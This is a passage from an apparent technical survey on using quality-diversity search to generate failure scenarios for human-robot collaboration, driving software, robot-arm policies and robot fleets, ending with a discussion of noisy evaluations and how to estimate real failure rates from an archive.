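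In the table, time stuck held up better than any other measure against small amounts of random noise, yet it was one of the two that failed with real players. Random noise tests whether a result survives small accidental errors, but these players differed systematically from the simulated person because they noticed the robot and stepped aside. One participant thought the robot was standing still out of courtesy and found this helpful.

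The study compared averages over three kitchens of each type, chosen for their extreme values. The results are good evidence that layouts can change how people share work with this robot. It is still unclear how well the simulation predicts the outcome in a kitchen from the middle of the archive.

### A person and an arm at one table

The bottle task lasts ten seconds at most. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) added a longer task, in which a person sticks labels on three packages while a robot arm stamps them. The person and the robot cannot work on the same package at once, so the robot infers where the person's hand is going and heads for the nearest other package that still needs a stamp. A scenario consists of the packages' six coordinates, and the objective is completion time, up to a limit of 100 seconds.

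The researchers ran the package task with two archives. One used the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability the robot assigned to a wrong package. This probability separates failures caused by a bad guess from failures in which the robot guessed correctly. The other archive used the length of the robot's path and the total time either partner spent waiting for a package.

Each search had a budget of 10,000 simulations. The surrogate model predicted two maps, showing where the robot's and the person's hands would go, and used them to predict the outcome. The searches in the last two rows of the table use this model, and the one in the final row also follows its gradients. The figures are QD scores.

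| Method | Bottles | Packages: distance and wrong guesses | Packages: path length and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| Surrogate | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| Surrogate with gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |

In the first two columns, both surrogate methods did significantly better than all the other methods. In the third, their lead over plain MAP-Elites could be due to chance. Slightly shifting the packages is enough to vary the robot's path, so random mutation works well there.

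The surrogate also saved computing time on the package task, because one simulation takes a couple of minutes. It did not save time on the shorter bottle task or in the maze and *Mario* experiments with DSAGE.

Through better search, the surrogate methods also found failures when the bottles are far apart and the user steers almost perfectly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had earlier concluded from their MAP-Elites archive that the arm performs well under those conditions.

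Varying the person made the surrogate less useful. In another experiment, Bhatt and colleagues let the search also choose the person's speed and rationality. CMA-MAE without a surrogate then scored almost the same as the surrogate method (120,687 and 120,790), and the version with gradients did worse than both. The researchers suspect that small changes in speed or rationality alter the person's path much more than a shifted package does, which makes the outcome hard to predict. The gains in the table may therefore not carry over to searches that vary partners as well as maps.

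The group also reversed the objective to look for arrangements that the pair finished quickly, and found two main kinds. With the packages well apart, the robot could tell early where the person was going, and the pair finished in 38 seconds. With the packages close together, the robot at one point gave a wrong package a probability of 0.8, but the detour was so short that the pair finished in only 31 seconds. A tester who looked only at failures might have concluded that wrong guesses always slow the team down.

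### Four failures on a real table

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the generated scenarios with a real arm, while a camera tracked the hand of a user who copied the simulated person's movements:

- The robot set off for a package because the person seemed more likely to go elsewhere. The person was heading for the same one, and the arm had to travel all the way back to another.
- The robot gave a wrong package a probability of 0.9 and slowed down. It was going to a third package anyway, so the mistake cost little time.
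- The robot guessed correctly, but its straight path between two parts of the table brought it close to its joint limits or to hitting itself. It had to stop and plan again.
- The pair worked smoothly until both needed the last package, and one had to wait.

The third and fourth cases have little to do with odd human behaviour. The fourth could happen to two people.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also reproduced some of their bottle scenarios on a real arm with joystick input. Neither study reports how many attempts succeeded, and in both, the researchers chose which scenarios to recreate.

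The package search also found failures that existed only in the simulator. For example, a small error in the model of the arm put some packages out of reach that the real arm could touch. Such failures would not occur on the real robot, even if the simulated person behaved well. Bhatt and colleagues fixed this error and other bugs during development.

### Populations of partners

In all these studies, the partner uses a fixed method with a few adjustable settings. For some tasks, people follow different conventions, and adjusting noise or speed will not turn one convention into another.

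The card game *Hanabi* is a standard example. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must play cards in the right order using a limited number of hints. Groups develop conventions about what a hint implies. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) cites a program that scores over 20 of 25 points with copies of itself but close to zero with a separately trained copy. Testing it only with its own copies would not reveal the low score.

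Canaan and colleagues built a pool of partners with MAP-Elites. Each partner is an ordered list of 15 rules from a set of 135, such as "discard the oldest card", and plays the first rule that applies. The archive sorts partners by how often each gives a hint when one is available, and by how much information it has on average about the cards it plays. Each measure has 20 intervals, so the archive has 400 cells.

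The objective is the score a partner achieves with a copy of itself, so this search looks for good players instead of harmful ones. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), the first version of the work, explains that it does so because a varied pool of very bad players would not be interesting to play with. It also says that variety stops a single narrow strategy from succeeding with the whole pool, and expresses the hope that such a pool would model human play better.

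Each of three runs, with a million candidates apiece, filled 310 or 311 cells. When a new candidate competed with an elite for a cell, the program replayed 100 games with each, which kept lucky players from holding their cells for long. The best partner in each run averaged about 20 points, and the whole pool averaged about 10. Partners who gave few hints but played only cards they knew a lot about were almost entirely missing, since two such players never learn enough to play a card.

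Partners from different runs that held the same cell chose the same action in only 62% of game situations, so a cell did not determine how its partner played. This variation helps a tester who wants new partners for every test, but one partner per cell is a small sample of the players who could belong there.

The researchers then built a player that estimates its partner's cell during the game and switches to a strategy that suits it. When they told this player the correct cell, it averaged 12.99 points, compared with 12.25 for a single all-round strategy. When the player had to estimate the cell itself, it averaged 10.37.

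Its estimates of the knowledge measure were wrong by 0.27 on average, or more than five cells. The likely cause is that Canaan and colleagues had measured each partner in games with a copy of itself, and partners behave differently with other teammates. For example, a partner that plays a card as soon as it seems safe will act on less information if it gets poor hints.

The same would happen in a robot test. If a tester picks a "cautious" partner from a pool, that partner may not be cautious with the robots under test. Testers can still take policies from the pool, but they should measure the partner's behaviour from the run with those robots, as in the kitchen study.

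### Would a real person do that?

A search for failures will exploit any behavior the simulation allows. If a simulated person can walk backwards into a robot, the search will probably find failures caused this way, whether or not real people ever do it. The objection that simulated partners do things people never do is therefore more serious for a search than for random tests.

The recreations on real arms show that the robot responds as it did in simulation when a person moves in a certain way. But the user in the package study followed a script, so the study didn't measure how often people move that way unprompted. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They argue that a study with free behaviour would need a very large number of participants, because the failures are rare, and would raise safety concerns. For example, if a failure occurs in one of 1,000 interactions, it takes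 about 3,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The kitchen study is stronger evidence because its participants played freely. Three of the five predicted differences appeared. This supports using simulated partners to choose which layouts to try with people, but not to predict deadlocks, which people seem to resolve better than programs do.

Some failures occur even when the person behaves sensibly. In the column-of-bottles scenario, the user steered almost perfectly. In the package study, Bhatt and colleagues limited the person's speed and rationality to plausible ranges, and the failures fell into broadly the same categories as with a fixed partner. If noise or rationality is one of the archive's measures, a tester can start with the failures in which the person behaves most sensibly.

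Even a perfectly rational simulated user is only a model, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest placing real objects where a failure occurred and watching whether participants do what the simulated user did. This is much more efficient than waiting for the situation to arise by chance. Nikolaidis also proposes searching over compact descriptions of behaviour learned from people, much as the map generators learn from human-made levels. Such a partner would stay closer to recorded habits, but the search might miss people whose habits nobody recorded. For *Hanabi*, Canaan and colleagues left open which cells human players would occupy.

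### From one partner to a robot team

Every robot study in this section pairs one robot with one person. Bhatt and colleagues believe their surrogate could be extended to several people and robots, but they did not try it. The *Hanabi* experiments also had two players.

The number of parameters is an obstacle for searches based on CMA-ES. Twenty warehouse workers with five waypoints each need 100 numbers, compared with nine for the entire bottle task. A tester could instead describe the whole group with four numbers, the average and spread of speed and of rationality, but this description could not specify one distracted worker at the only doorway.

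Some measures also need a new definition for larger teams. Concurrent motion is the share of time when both partners are active. If "both" becomes "all" in a team of 20, a single robot that always waits reduces the value to zero, even if the other 19 never stop. The average share of active robots would be 95%, which describes that team better. The difference in workload could become the spread of deliveries across the robots.

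Using more than one robot can also cause failures that no single-robot test can show. The stamping robot takes the nearest package that the person does not seem to want. Two robots following this rule side by side would choose the same package and get in each other's way, even if both had judged correctly what the person wanted. A search could vary the packages and the person's path to find arrangements where this conflict happens often.

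The subtraction from the kitchen study should be the easiest method to apply to robot teams. A tester can run a team twice in the same scenario, once with robots that know everyone's current goal and once with robots that have to infer it. A large gap between the two results points to a coordination problem, while poor results in both runs suggest that the building is too cramped or the team too large.

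## Diverse failure tests for cars and single robots

Researchers who generate driving tests usually test the software of one car, even when other road users appear in the scenario. Like testers of robot teams, they have found that a search can produce the same failure hundreds of times. *BehAVExplor* (2023), which describes a fuzz tester for self-driving software, notes that these repeats add to the work of analysing failures. Driving studies therefore often count distinct failures. For example, *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) reports that its method found 10% to 39% more distinct traffic violations than the best competing method.

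Driving researchers began to map failures by features that a person can interpret, because a count of failures does not show developers which roads cause trouble.

### A map of difficult roads

*DEEPHYPERION* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied MAP-Elites to a neural network that steers a simulated car from camera images. The car has to stay in the right-hand lane of an otherwise empty road. Each road has ten control points joined by a smooth curve, and the points are 25 m apart at the start of the search. A mutation shifts the points slightly, and the program tries again if the new road crosses itself or leaves a square of fixed size.

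The objective is the smallest value of w/2 − d during the drive, where w is the width of the lane and d is the car's distance from the lane's centre. A negative value means the car left its lane, which counts as a failure. The search looks for low values, so near misses guide it, as in *RSFuzz*.

The four researchers chose the map's features by a procedure that would also suit other kinds of robot. They looked at 40 generated roads, noted the properties that seemed to matter and settled disagreements in a meeting. They then rated another 400 roads and looked for formulas that matched the ratings.

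| Feature | Formula | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | radius of the tightest curve | 0.58 |
| Complexity | number of turns of more than 5° | 0.63 |
| Range of directions | number of 10° compass sectors the road covers | 0.66 |

This procedure can also rule out a feature. In a parallel test on handwritten digits, the raters often disagreed about how smooth a digit was, and the best formula had a correlation of only 0.05 with their ratings, so Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped smoothness. For the car, they added features for its average position in the lane and how much its steering angle varied.

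The DeepHyperion study ran ten 10-hour searches for each of five pairs of features. The baseline was DeepJanus, an earlier tool that looks for pairs of similar roads where the car can handle only one. On the map of the two driving features, DeepHyperion found failures in 53.4 cells on average and DeepJanus in about five. In total, DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failures per search, depending on the features, and DeepJanus found 5.2. Some of this gap arises because DeepJanus looks for the boundary between success and failure rather than for as many failures as possible.

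To see which features are associated with failure, the researchers calculated, for each cell, the share of all generated roads on which the car left its lane. They highlighted a cell if this share was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. With the usual 95% interval, a cell where the car failed on every road would need at least eight roads to be highlighted.

The map of turns and tightest curve had no clear region of frequent failure. The researchers describe two highlighted regions, both on maps that included the car's position in the lane, and suggest that features of behaviour may explain failures better than features of the road. That conclusion is partly circular, because a car that spends most of the drive near the edge of its lane is already close to leaving it, and the objective measures the same distance at the worst moment of the drive. The more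 useful finding for a developer is that a very sharp turn was dangerous when the car also drove near the edge.

### Running the same roads in two simulators

A failure map may depend on the simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) used DeepHyperion to test whether two general-purpose simulators together predict failures better than either one alone. The pair, called "digital siblings", is a cheaper alternative to a digital twin, which reproduces a particular vehicle but can take years to build and is seldom available to small testing companies. One sibling, BeamNG, models a car as masses joined by springs, while the other, Udacity, treats it as a rigid body.

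The method has four steps:

1. Run DeepHyperion separately in each simulator, with the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest curve as measures.
2. Run each simulator's roads in the other one too, so that both maps contain the same roads.
3. Compute the share of failures in each cell, once per simulator.
4. Multiply the two shares.

The product is high only where both simulators show many failures. In one cell, with three turns, a network sometimes failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product was zero. The network did not fail in the digital twin either. In another cell, with one sharp turn, it failed every time in both simulators and half the time in the twin.

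Multiplying the failure shares from the two simulators is a cautious rule, and sometimes too cautious. If a car fails on the same half of a cell's roads in both simulators, each share is 0.5 and the product is 0.25, although the simulators agree on every road. The product also hides a real failure that only one simulator can reproduce.

Biagiola and colleagues compared the maps with a digital twin of the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. The physical car did not drive the test roads. An earlier study had found that three steering networks produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles in the twin and on the physical car. This supports using the twin in place of the physical car, but the two could steer similarly overall and still fail on different roads.

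The tests covered three steering networks, each trained once on plain simulator images and once on images that another network had altered to look like camera pictures. The table shows the correlation between the failure shares in each map and those in the twin.

| Network | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur | simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
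| Epoch | simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2 | camera-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | camera-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | camera-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |
| Mean | | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The combined map did best in four of the six cases, but its average is barely above that of BeamNG alone. A tester without a twin cannot tell which simulator is worse, and the combined map's main benefit is that it avoids most of the loss from choosing that one. However, the tester has to run every road twice.

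The correlations are lower for the camera-like images, except for Epoch in Udacity. Networks trained on those images also drove better, completing 95% of ordinary roads in the twin, compared with 69% for the others. Lower correlations are unsurprising when there are fewer failures to predict, but they still suggest that prediction gets harder as the system under test improves.

The researchers also tried to predict the twin's failures from near misses, using the car's maximum distance from the centre of its lane. They scored each prediction by how well it ranked the failing cells above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. For the combined map, near misses predicted better than failure shares in three cases and worse in the other three. The largest improvement was from 0.40 to 0.63, for Dave-2 on camera-like images, and the largest loss was less than 0.04. Recording near misses requires nothing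 extra, so a tester might as well compare both.

### Evolving another driver

None of these roads has any traffic. *EvoDriver*, presented in April 2026, adds a second vehicle and evolves the program that drives it. Each program is a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that the vehicle works through repeatedly as it drives. As a hypothetical example, a tree could make the second vehicle speed up when the tested car starts to merge and brake once the two are side by side. The demonstrations include a merging lane and an intersection where the roads meet at an angle.

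EvoDriver uses novelty search and measures novelty by how the tested car responds rather than by what the other vehicle does. A slight hesitation that makes the tested car brake, wait and then pull out too late could therefore count as much more novel than a wild swerve that it ignores. SwarmFlawFinder's influence patterns also depend on how the tested system responds, but its hostile drone could only follow one of four fixed behaviours, whereas EvoDriver's search can assemble manoeuvres that no developer thought of.

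The developers report that this exposed undesirable behaviour, including edge cases that other tests might miss. They describe the framework as a proof of concept. Novelty search has no failure objective, so many of the evolved encounters may be harmless, and someone has to decide which ones matter. A crash could also be entirely the other driver's fault. Testers could rerun the encounter with a more cautious version of the tested car, as MADRID does with its reference policies, and keep it only if that version avoids the crash.

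### Variety as a second objective

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, tested directly whether rewarding variety leads to more distinct failures. They extended INDAGO, a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies. INDAGO trains a surrogate model on records from the policy's own training, when the policy often failed, and then uses a genetic algorithm to search for scenarios with a high predicted chance of failure. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, adds a second objective, the distance between a scenario and those the search has already selected, and does not use a grid.

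Each search produces a set of scenarios that trade off the two objectives, and the program picks one. It can take the scenario with the highest predicted chance of failure or a compromise called the knee point, beyond which a small gain in one objective means a large loss in the other. The program then adds the scenario to its collection and searches again.

To count distinct failures, Bartlett and colleagues grouped the failed runs by the robot's path. They ran each tool 50 times on three simulated systems. The table gives medians.

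| System under test | Distinct failures, INDAGO | Distinct failures, INDAGO-Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Car that parks between other cars | 5 | 7 |
| Car that follows a track | 3 | 5.5 |
| Walking humanoid | 1 | 1 |

In the parking task, INDAGO found more failures in total, with a median of 14.5 compared with 10, but fewer kinds of failure. When the researchers grouped the failing scenarios by their settings, the median INDAGO run had all of them in one group.

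The two cars improved for different reasons. In the parking task, with the better of two search algorithms, choosing the knee point produced seven distinct failures, compared with four for choosing the highest predicted chance of failure. On the track, choosing the highest predicted chance of failure did slightly better, with six distinct failures compared with 5 or 5.5. Bartlett and colleagues nevertheless describe the knee point as consistently better. Results on the track varied widely, with an interquartile range of six distinct failures around the median of 5.5. The humanoid failed too rarely in these tests for its failures to vary much.

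INDAGO-Nexus also took 18% to 67% less time to find its first failure. The 67% figure, for the track, is less reliable than the others because some configurations ran on a considerably faster computer.

### Measures from inside the policy

All these methods need someone to define the measures by which scenarios differ. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, published in October 2026, takes those measures from the robot's own neural network. Its method, Q-DEG, tests policies that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate".

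A scenario has 25 numbers, which set the object positions, the camera's position and angle, the light's position, and the colours of the background and reflections. The instruction stays fixed, so a mutation can make it false, for example by moving the bowl far from the plate. A solver then repairs the scene by making the changes with the smallest possible sum of squares. If the two objects are 30 cm apart and "next to" allows 20 cm, moving each by 5 cm gives a sum of 5² + 5² = 50, while moving only the bowl by 10 cm gives 100, so the solver moves both. Q-DEG also subtracts the repair's sum of squared changes from the scene's score, so the search favours scenes that need little repair.

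To compute the measures, the program records the activity of the network's last hidden layer before the network chooses its first movement. This activity consists of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the policy. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, reduces them to two. On sample scenes, these two directions accounted for about half of the variation. CMA-MAE searches the 100 by 100 grid they form.

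The objective is the share of a scene's four runs that fail, or zero if all four fail. The researchers wanted scenes that the policy sometimes solves, because they later trained it on its own successes. This rule discards some severe failures. If a policy succeeds in 10% of runs on a scene, it has a 0.9⁴ = 66% chance of failing all four, and the scene then scores zero. Someone who only wants to find failures should keep these scenes and check in another way that they are solvable.

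The tests of Q-DEG used three policies, each of which succeeded in more than 96% of runs on ten ordinary tasks. With 3,200 runs, enough to try 800 scenes, Q-DEG found hundreds of scenes that each policy solved only some of the time. The two alternatives were random changes near the ordinary scenes and CMA-ES, which looked only for a high failure rate. CMA-ES found about as many inconsistently solved scenes as Q-DEG for two of the policies, but Q-DEG found more than either alternative for π₀.₅, the strongest of the three on the ordinary tasks.

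Q-DEG's scenes were also the most varied for all three policies. The researchers measured variety with a separate image-recognition network rather than Q-DEG's own measures. But that network compares the first image of each scene, and two scenes that look very different may expose the same weakness.

Sampling evenly over the whole permitted range found 179 usable scenes for π₀.₅, but only 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π₀-FAST, because these two weaker policies nearly always failed.

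The researchers set some scenes aside and reran them, which indicates how repeatable the failures were. A scene qualified only if the policy had failed at least once in four runs, so its initial success rate was at most 75%. On the set-aside scenes made by random changes, π₀.₅ succeeded in 77% of the new runs, so many of the original failures must have been occasional. On the scenes from Q-DEG, it succeeded in only 38%.

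Retraining on the successful runs had uneven results. The table shows success rates before and after retraining on Q-DEG's scenes.

| Test scenes | π₀-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| Random changes | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| CMA-ES | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

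π₀-FAST hardly improved on scenes like those it had trained on, and it became noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks. On average over the four sets, the policies retrained on Q-DEG's scenes still did better than those retrained on scenes from the other two methods, though for π₀.₅ the lead over CMA-ES was less than two points.

In a further test on a real arm, π₀.₅ reached for the correct bowl more consistently after retraining with Q-DEG, which is evidence that the training helped outside the simulator. The researchers did not rebuild the failing scenes on a real table, so it is unknown how many of those failures would occur on a real arm.

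### Named features or learned ones

An engineer can respond to a failure described as "one turn, very sharp" by adding such roads to the training data or lowering the car's speed there. The two coordinates of a Q-DEG cell have no meaning on their own, so the engineer has to open the stored scene and guess what matters in it.

Learned measures have the advantage that nobody has to think of them in advance. The search for failures of the bottle-fetching arm had no measure for how the bottles lined up, which turned out to cause one of the failures. Measures learned from a policy's internal activity might have distinguished such scenes, but they might also have separated scenes by something irrelevant, such as the colour of the table, because the directions of greatest variation in that activity need not be related to failure.

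Learned measures also depend on the policy. Retraining changes the network's internal activity, so the same scene can land in a different cell, and the old and new archives are no longer comparable. Measures such as the number of turns in a road don't depend on the policy. A tester could avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the old network just to compute the learned measures.

There is no direct evidence yet that learned measures find more than named ones. The Q-DEG experiments did not include a QD search with named features such as camera height or the distance between objects. But the 25 numbers behind each scene have plain meanings, so a tester can search with learned measures and sort the results by named ones afterwards. Zohdinasab and colleagues did something similar when they placed the roads from every tool on the same maps to compare them.

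### From one vehicle to a team

Combining two simulators should transfer to robot teams fairly easily, because it requires only measures and a failure rate for each cell. In a crowd of robots, a tiny difference in friction can decide which robot gets stuck, so two simulators will often give different results for individual robots. This matters less because the method compares cells, and both simulators may still show teams of 40 jamming at narrow gaps. The procedure for choosing features would also work if people watched recordings of a swarm instead of looking at roads.

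The distance that INDAGO-Nexus uses to reward variety would need a correction for multi-robot tests. If two identical robots that start at (1, 1) and (9, 9) swap places, the list of coordinates changes from (1, 1, 9, 9) to (9, 9, 1, 1), a distance of 16, although the test is the same. A search that rewarded this distance could fill its collection with copies of one scenario. Before measuring distance, the program should match each robot in one scenario to the nearest robot in the other.

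Learned measures have the same difficulty and a further one. Twenty robots with 1,024 numbers each produce 20,480 numbers in an arbitrary order. Averaging over the robots removes the order but gives each robot only a twentieth of the weight, so a scenario in which one robot sees something strange would look almost normal. Q-DEG also records the network's activity only at the start of a run, but a traffic jam may take minutes to form. This method can't be applied to a swarm that follows hand-written rules, because such a swarm has no hidden layer to record.

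A fleet version of EvoDriver could replace the second vehicle with a forklift or a person moving through the fleet. One tested car responds with a single path, but a fleet's response has to be described for the whole group, such as by how many robots brake and how far the last of them is from the forklift. A forklift that stops one robot would then count as a different test from one that stops a whole aisle, even if the nearest robot reacts the same way in both.

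## Whether the failures found are real, repeatable and likely

Suppose an archive contains a floor plan on which a warehouse fleet failed in all five simulated runs. Before anyone changes the fleet's software, they need to know three things that the QD score doesn't measure: whether the failure would happen again, whether it could happen outside the simulator, and how often the fleet will meet such conditions.

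### How luck wins a cell

If the fleet fails half the time on a plan, the chance of five failures in five runs is 0.5⁵, or 0.031. But a long search may try 100 such plans in the same cell. The chance that at least one of them fails all five runs is 1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. MAP-Elites keeps the highest score, so the cell will almost certainly show a failure rate of 100%.

This score also keeps out plans on which the fleet fails more often. MAP-Elites replaces an elite only with a plan that scores higher, so it would discard even a plan on which the fleet always fails, because that plan could at best equal the elite's score.

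More runs per plan reduce the exaggeration but don't remove it. With 20 runs each, the best of the 100 plans would typically fail 15 or 16 times, so a true failure rate of 50% would look like 75% or 80%. The search would also need four times as many simulations.

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in searches for controllers. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) gives the example of a controller that makes a robot walk only 1% of the time but enters the archive because its single test run went well. To measure the effect of such lucky runs, Flageat and Cully reran every elite 512 times in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) and built a corrected archive from the medians. For a two-legged walking robot, MAP-Elites had a lower corrected QD score than a version that only tried random controllers. MAP-Elites keeps testing variations of the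 same solutions, which gives it many chances for a lucky result.

Lucky evaluations matter less for test scenarios than for controllers. A controller that works once in 100 attempts is useless, but a plan on which two robots collide once in 100 runs has still exposed a possible collision. The only error in the archive is its estimate of how often the collision happens.

### Elites that belong in another cell

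Noise can also put an elite in the wrong cell. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* measured this for controllers of a simulated drone swarm. The archive had 10,000 cells and used three noisy measures of the swarm's behavior. The objective had no noise because it depended only on the controller's parameters, so the losses below come entirely from noise in the measures.

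The researchers gave each candidate one, five or ten runs during the search. They then reran the elites and sorted them into the grid again, where elites that landed in the same cell competed for it. The table shows the number of filled cells.

| Runs per candidate | End of search | After 20 reruns per elite | After 100 reruns per elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 823 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,957 | 857 | 724 |
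| 10 | 1,841 | 859 | 743 |

When the search ran each candidate once, about three quarters of the apparent variety disappeared in reruns. Running each candidate ten times took 400,000 simulations instead of 40,000, but the archive had only 43 more filled cells after 100 reruns. That gain could be chance, since the number of filled cells typically varied by about 100 between repeated searches.

Searching quickly and then rerunning the elites was more efficient here. One run per candidate and 20 reruns per elite took about 99,000 simulations and left 823 cells. With five runs per candidate, the total rose to about 239,000 simulations for 857 cells.

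Elites at the edge of the archive had often reached their rare cells through an unusual run, with results at the extreme of what the same elite usually produced. Testers therefore need to be especially careful with the most extreme cells, which may look the most interesting.

This problem affects measures of behaviour, such as the share of time that robots spend waiting, but not measures that the scenario fixes in advance, such as team size or obstacle count, because those are the same in every run.

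### Reruns and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to rerun the elites after the search and ignore the original results. If the fleet failed in five of five runs during the search and in 11 of 20 fresh ones, the best estimate is 11/20, or 55%. Pooling all 25 runs would give 64%, which is biased upward because the first five runs helped to select the plan. Qian and colleagues ran a thorough version of this check, with 200 instances per map.

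Rerunning each elite in an archive of 2,500 20 times takes 50,000 simulations, or 15 days on one computer at 26 seconds per run. A tester can save time by rerunning every elite five times and then testing only the worst ones further. The final estimate should use only the last set of runs, because the earlier ones were used to select those elites.

Rerunning scenarios at the end cannot recover good ones that were replaced in their cells by lucky ones, so several QD algorithms deal with noise during the search. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) introduced Deep-Grid, and *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) introduced ARIA. Extract-ME, the newest algorithm in the table, comes from *Extract-QD Framework* by Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025).

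| Method | Approach | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | runs every candidate the same number of times, often 32 | tries far fewer candidates on the same budget |
| Adaptive sampling | reruns an elite when a newcomer fails to beat it | hard to spread over many processors |
| Archive-Sampling | reruns the whole archive in every round | impossible if the archive is larger than the budget for a round |
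| Deep-Grid | keeps up to 32 solutions per cell and lets any newcomer replace one | struggles if noise is large compared with the cells |
| Extract-ME | uses a quarter of each round to rerun elites | leaves fewer runs for new candidates |
| ARIA | makes the solutions in a finished archive more repeatable | needs roughly ten times as many runs as the others |

Flageat and Cully found that fixed sampling did surprisingly badly. They think it rejects unreliable early solutions that could have led to better ones.

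Given 128 runs per round, Extract-ME tries 96 new candidates and reruns 32 elites. It keeps up to eight solutions per cell, so another can replace the elite if it turns out to belong in a different cell. Flageat and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm and three walking robots. It matched the best existing method on every task except the hardest, where it beat them all.

That makes Extract-ME a reasonable first choice, but the experiments allowed 1,024 runs per round, which would take more than seven hours on one computer for a swarm that needs 26 seconds per run. The methods were also tested on finding controllers, which users want to behave consistently. Some of these methods favour consistent solutions, so they could discard a scenario that causes a serious collision only occasionally.

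### When the same test gives a different result

Reruns normally use new random numbers to estimate how often a failure occurs. A developer who wants to find its cause also needs to replay the exact run. Reusing the same random seed often fails to reproduce the run, although in theory it should. Software engineers call tests with this problem flaky.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) traces this to physics calculations, image rendering and processes that run at the same time. The tested software can also cause it. In one of the paper's examples, the simulator of an elevator system is deterministic, but the software assigns elevators using a genetic algorithm, which makes random choices.

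Estimates of test flakiness vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. These figures are for cars, and the rate could be higher for robot teams, whose jams can depend on tiny differences between runs.

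A tester can check for this by running each elite twice with the same seed and comparing the paths. Discarding every flaky test, as the 2022 study did, would be a mistake for a swarm, because jams that depend on exact timing are likely to be flaky and can occur in real swarms too. It is better to keep each flaky scenario, record the full run and report a failure rate.

### The share of failing cells is not a failure rate

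If 40% of an archive's cells contain a failure, the team does not fail in 40% of its missions. Some cells describe conditions that almost never occur, and the elite is the worst scenario found in its cell, not a typical one. The probability of failure per mission is

P(failure) = Σ p·q

where the sum covers all cells, p is the share of missions whose conditions fall in the cell, and q is the average failure rate over those missions.

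In this invented example, a warehouse archive has 100 cells, and the search found a failure in 40 of them.

| Conditions | Cells | Failure found | Share of missions | Average failure rate | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 60 | no | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| Crowded | 30 | yes | 4.5% | 5% | 0.225% |
| Very crowded | 10 | yes | 0.5% | 40% | 0.2% |
| All | 100 | | 100% | | 0.52% |

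The overall risk is about half a percent. If the fleet failed every run on each of the 40 failing elites, using the elites' failure rates instead of the averages would give an estimate of at least 5%, almost ten times too high.

The share of failing cells also depends on how the tester draws the grid. Splitting each of the 40 failing cells into four could produce 160 failing cells out of 220, or 73%, without changing the fleet's risk.

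An archive with few failing cells can also be misleading. If only one cell in 100 contains a failure, but that cell covers 30% of missions and the fleet fails in 10% of those, the fleet fails in at least 3% of all missions.

The largest uncertainty in the example is in the cells where the search found nothing. If their average failure rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the total would rise from 0.52% to about 1.4%. Confirming the lower rate would take about 3,000 ordinary runs without a failure.

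Estimating p requires records of how often each set of conditions occurs, which a new site does not have. To estimate q, the tester should draw new random scenarios within each cell, in proportion to how often they occur in use, instead of reusing the scenarios from the search.

A small risk of failure per mission becomes a large one over many missions. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), from Holiday Robotics, points out that a robot with a 95% success rate per job completes 20 jobs in a row only 36% of the time, if the jobs are independent. If missions are also independent, a fleet with a 0.52% risk of failure per mission has about a 65% chance of at least one failure in 200 missions.

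### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

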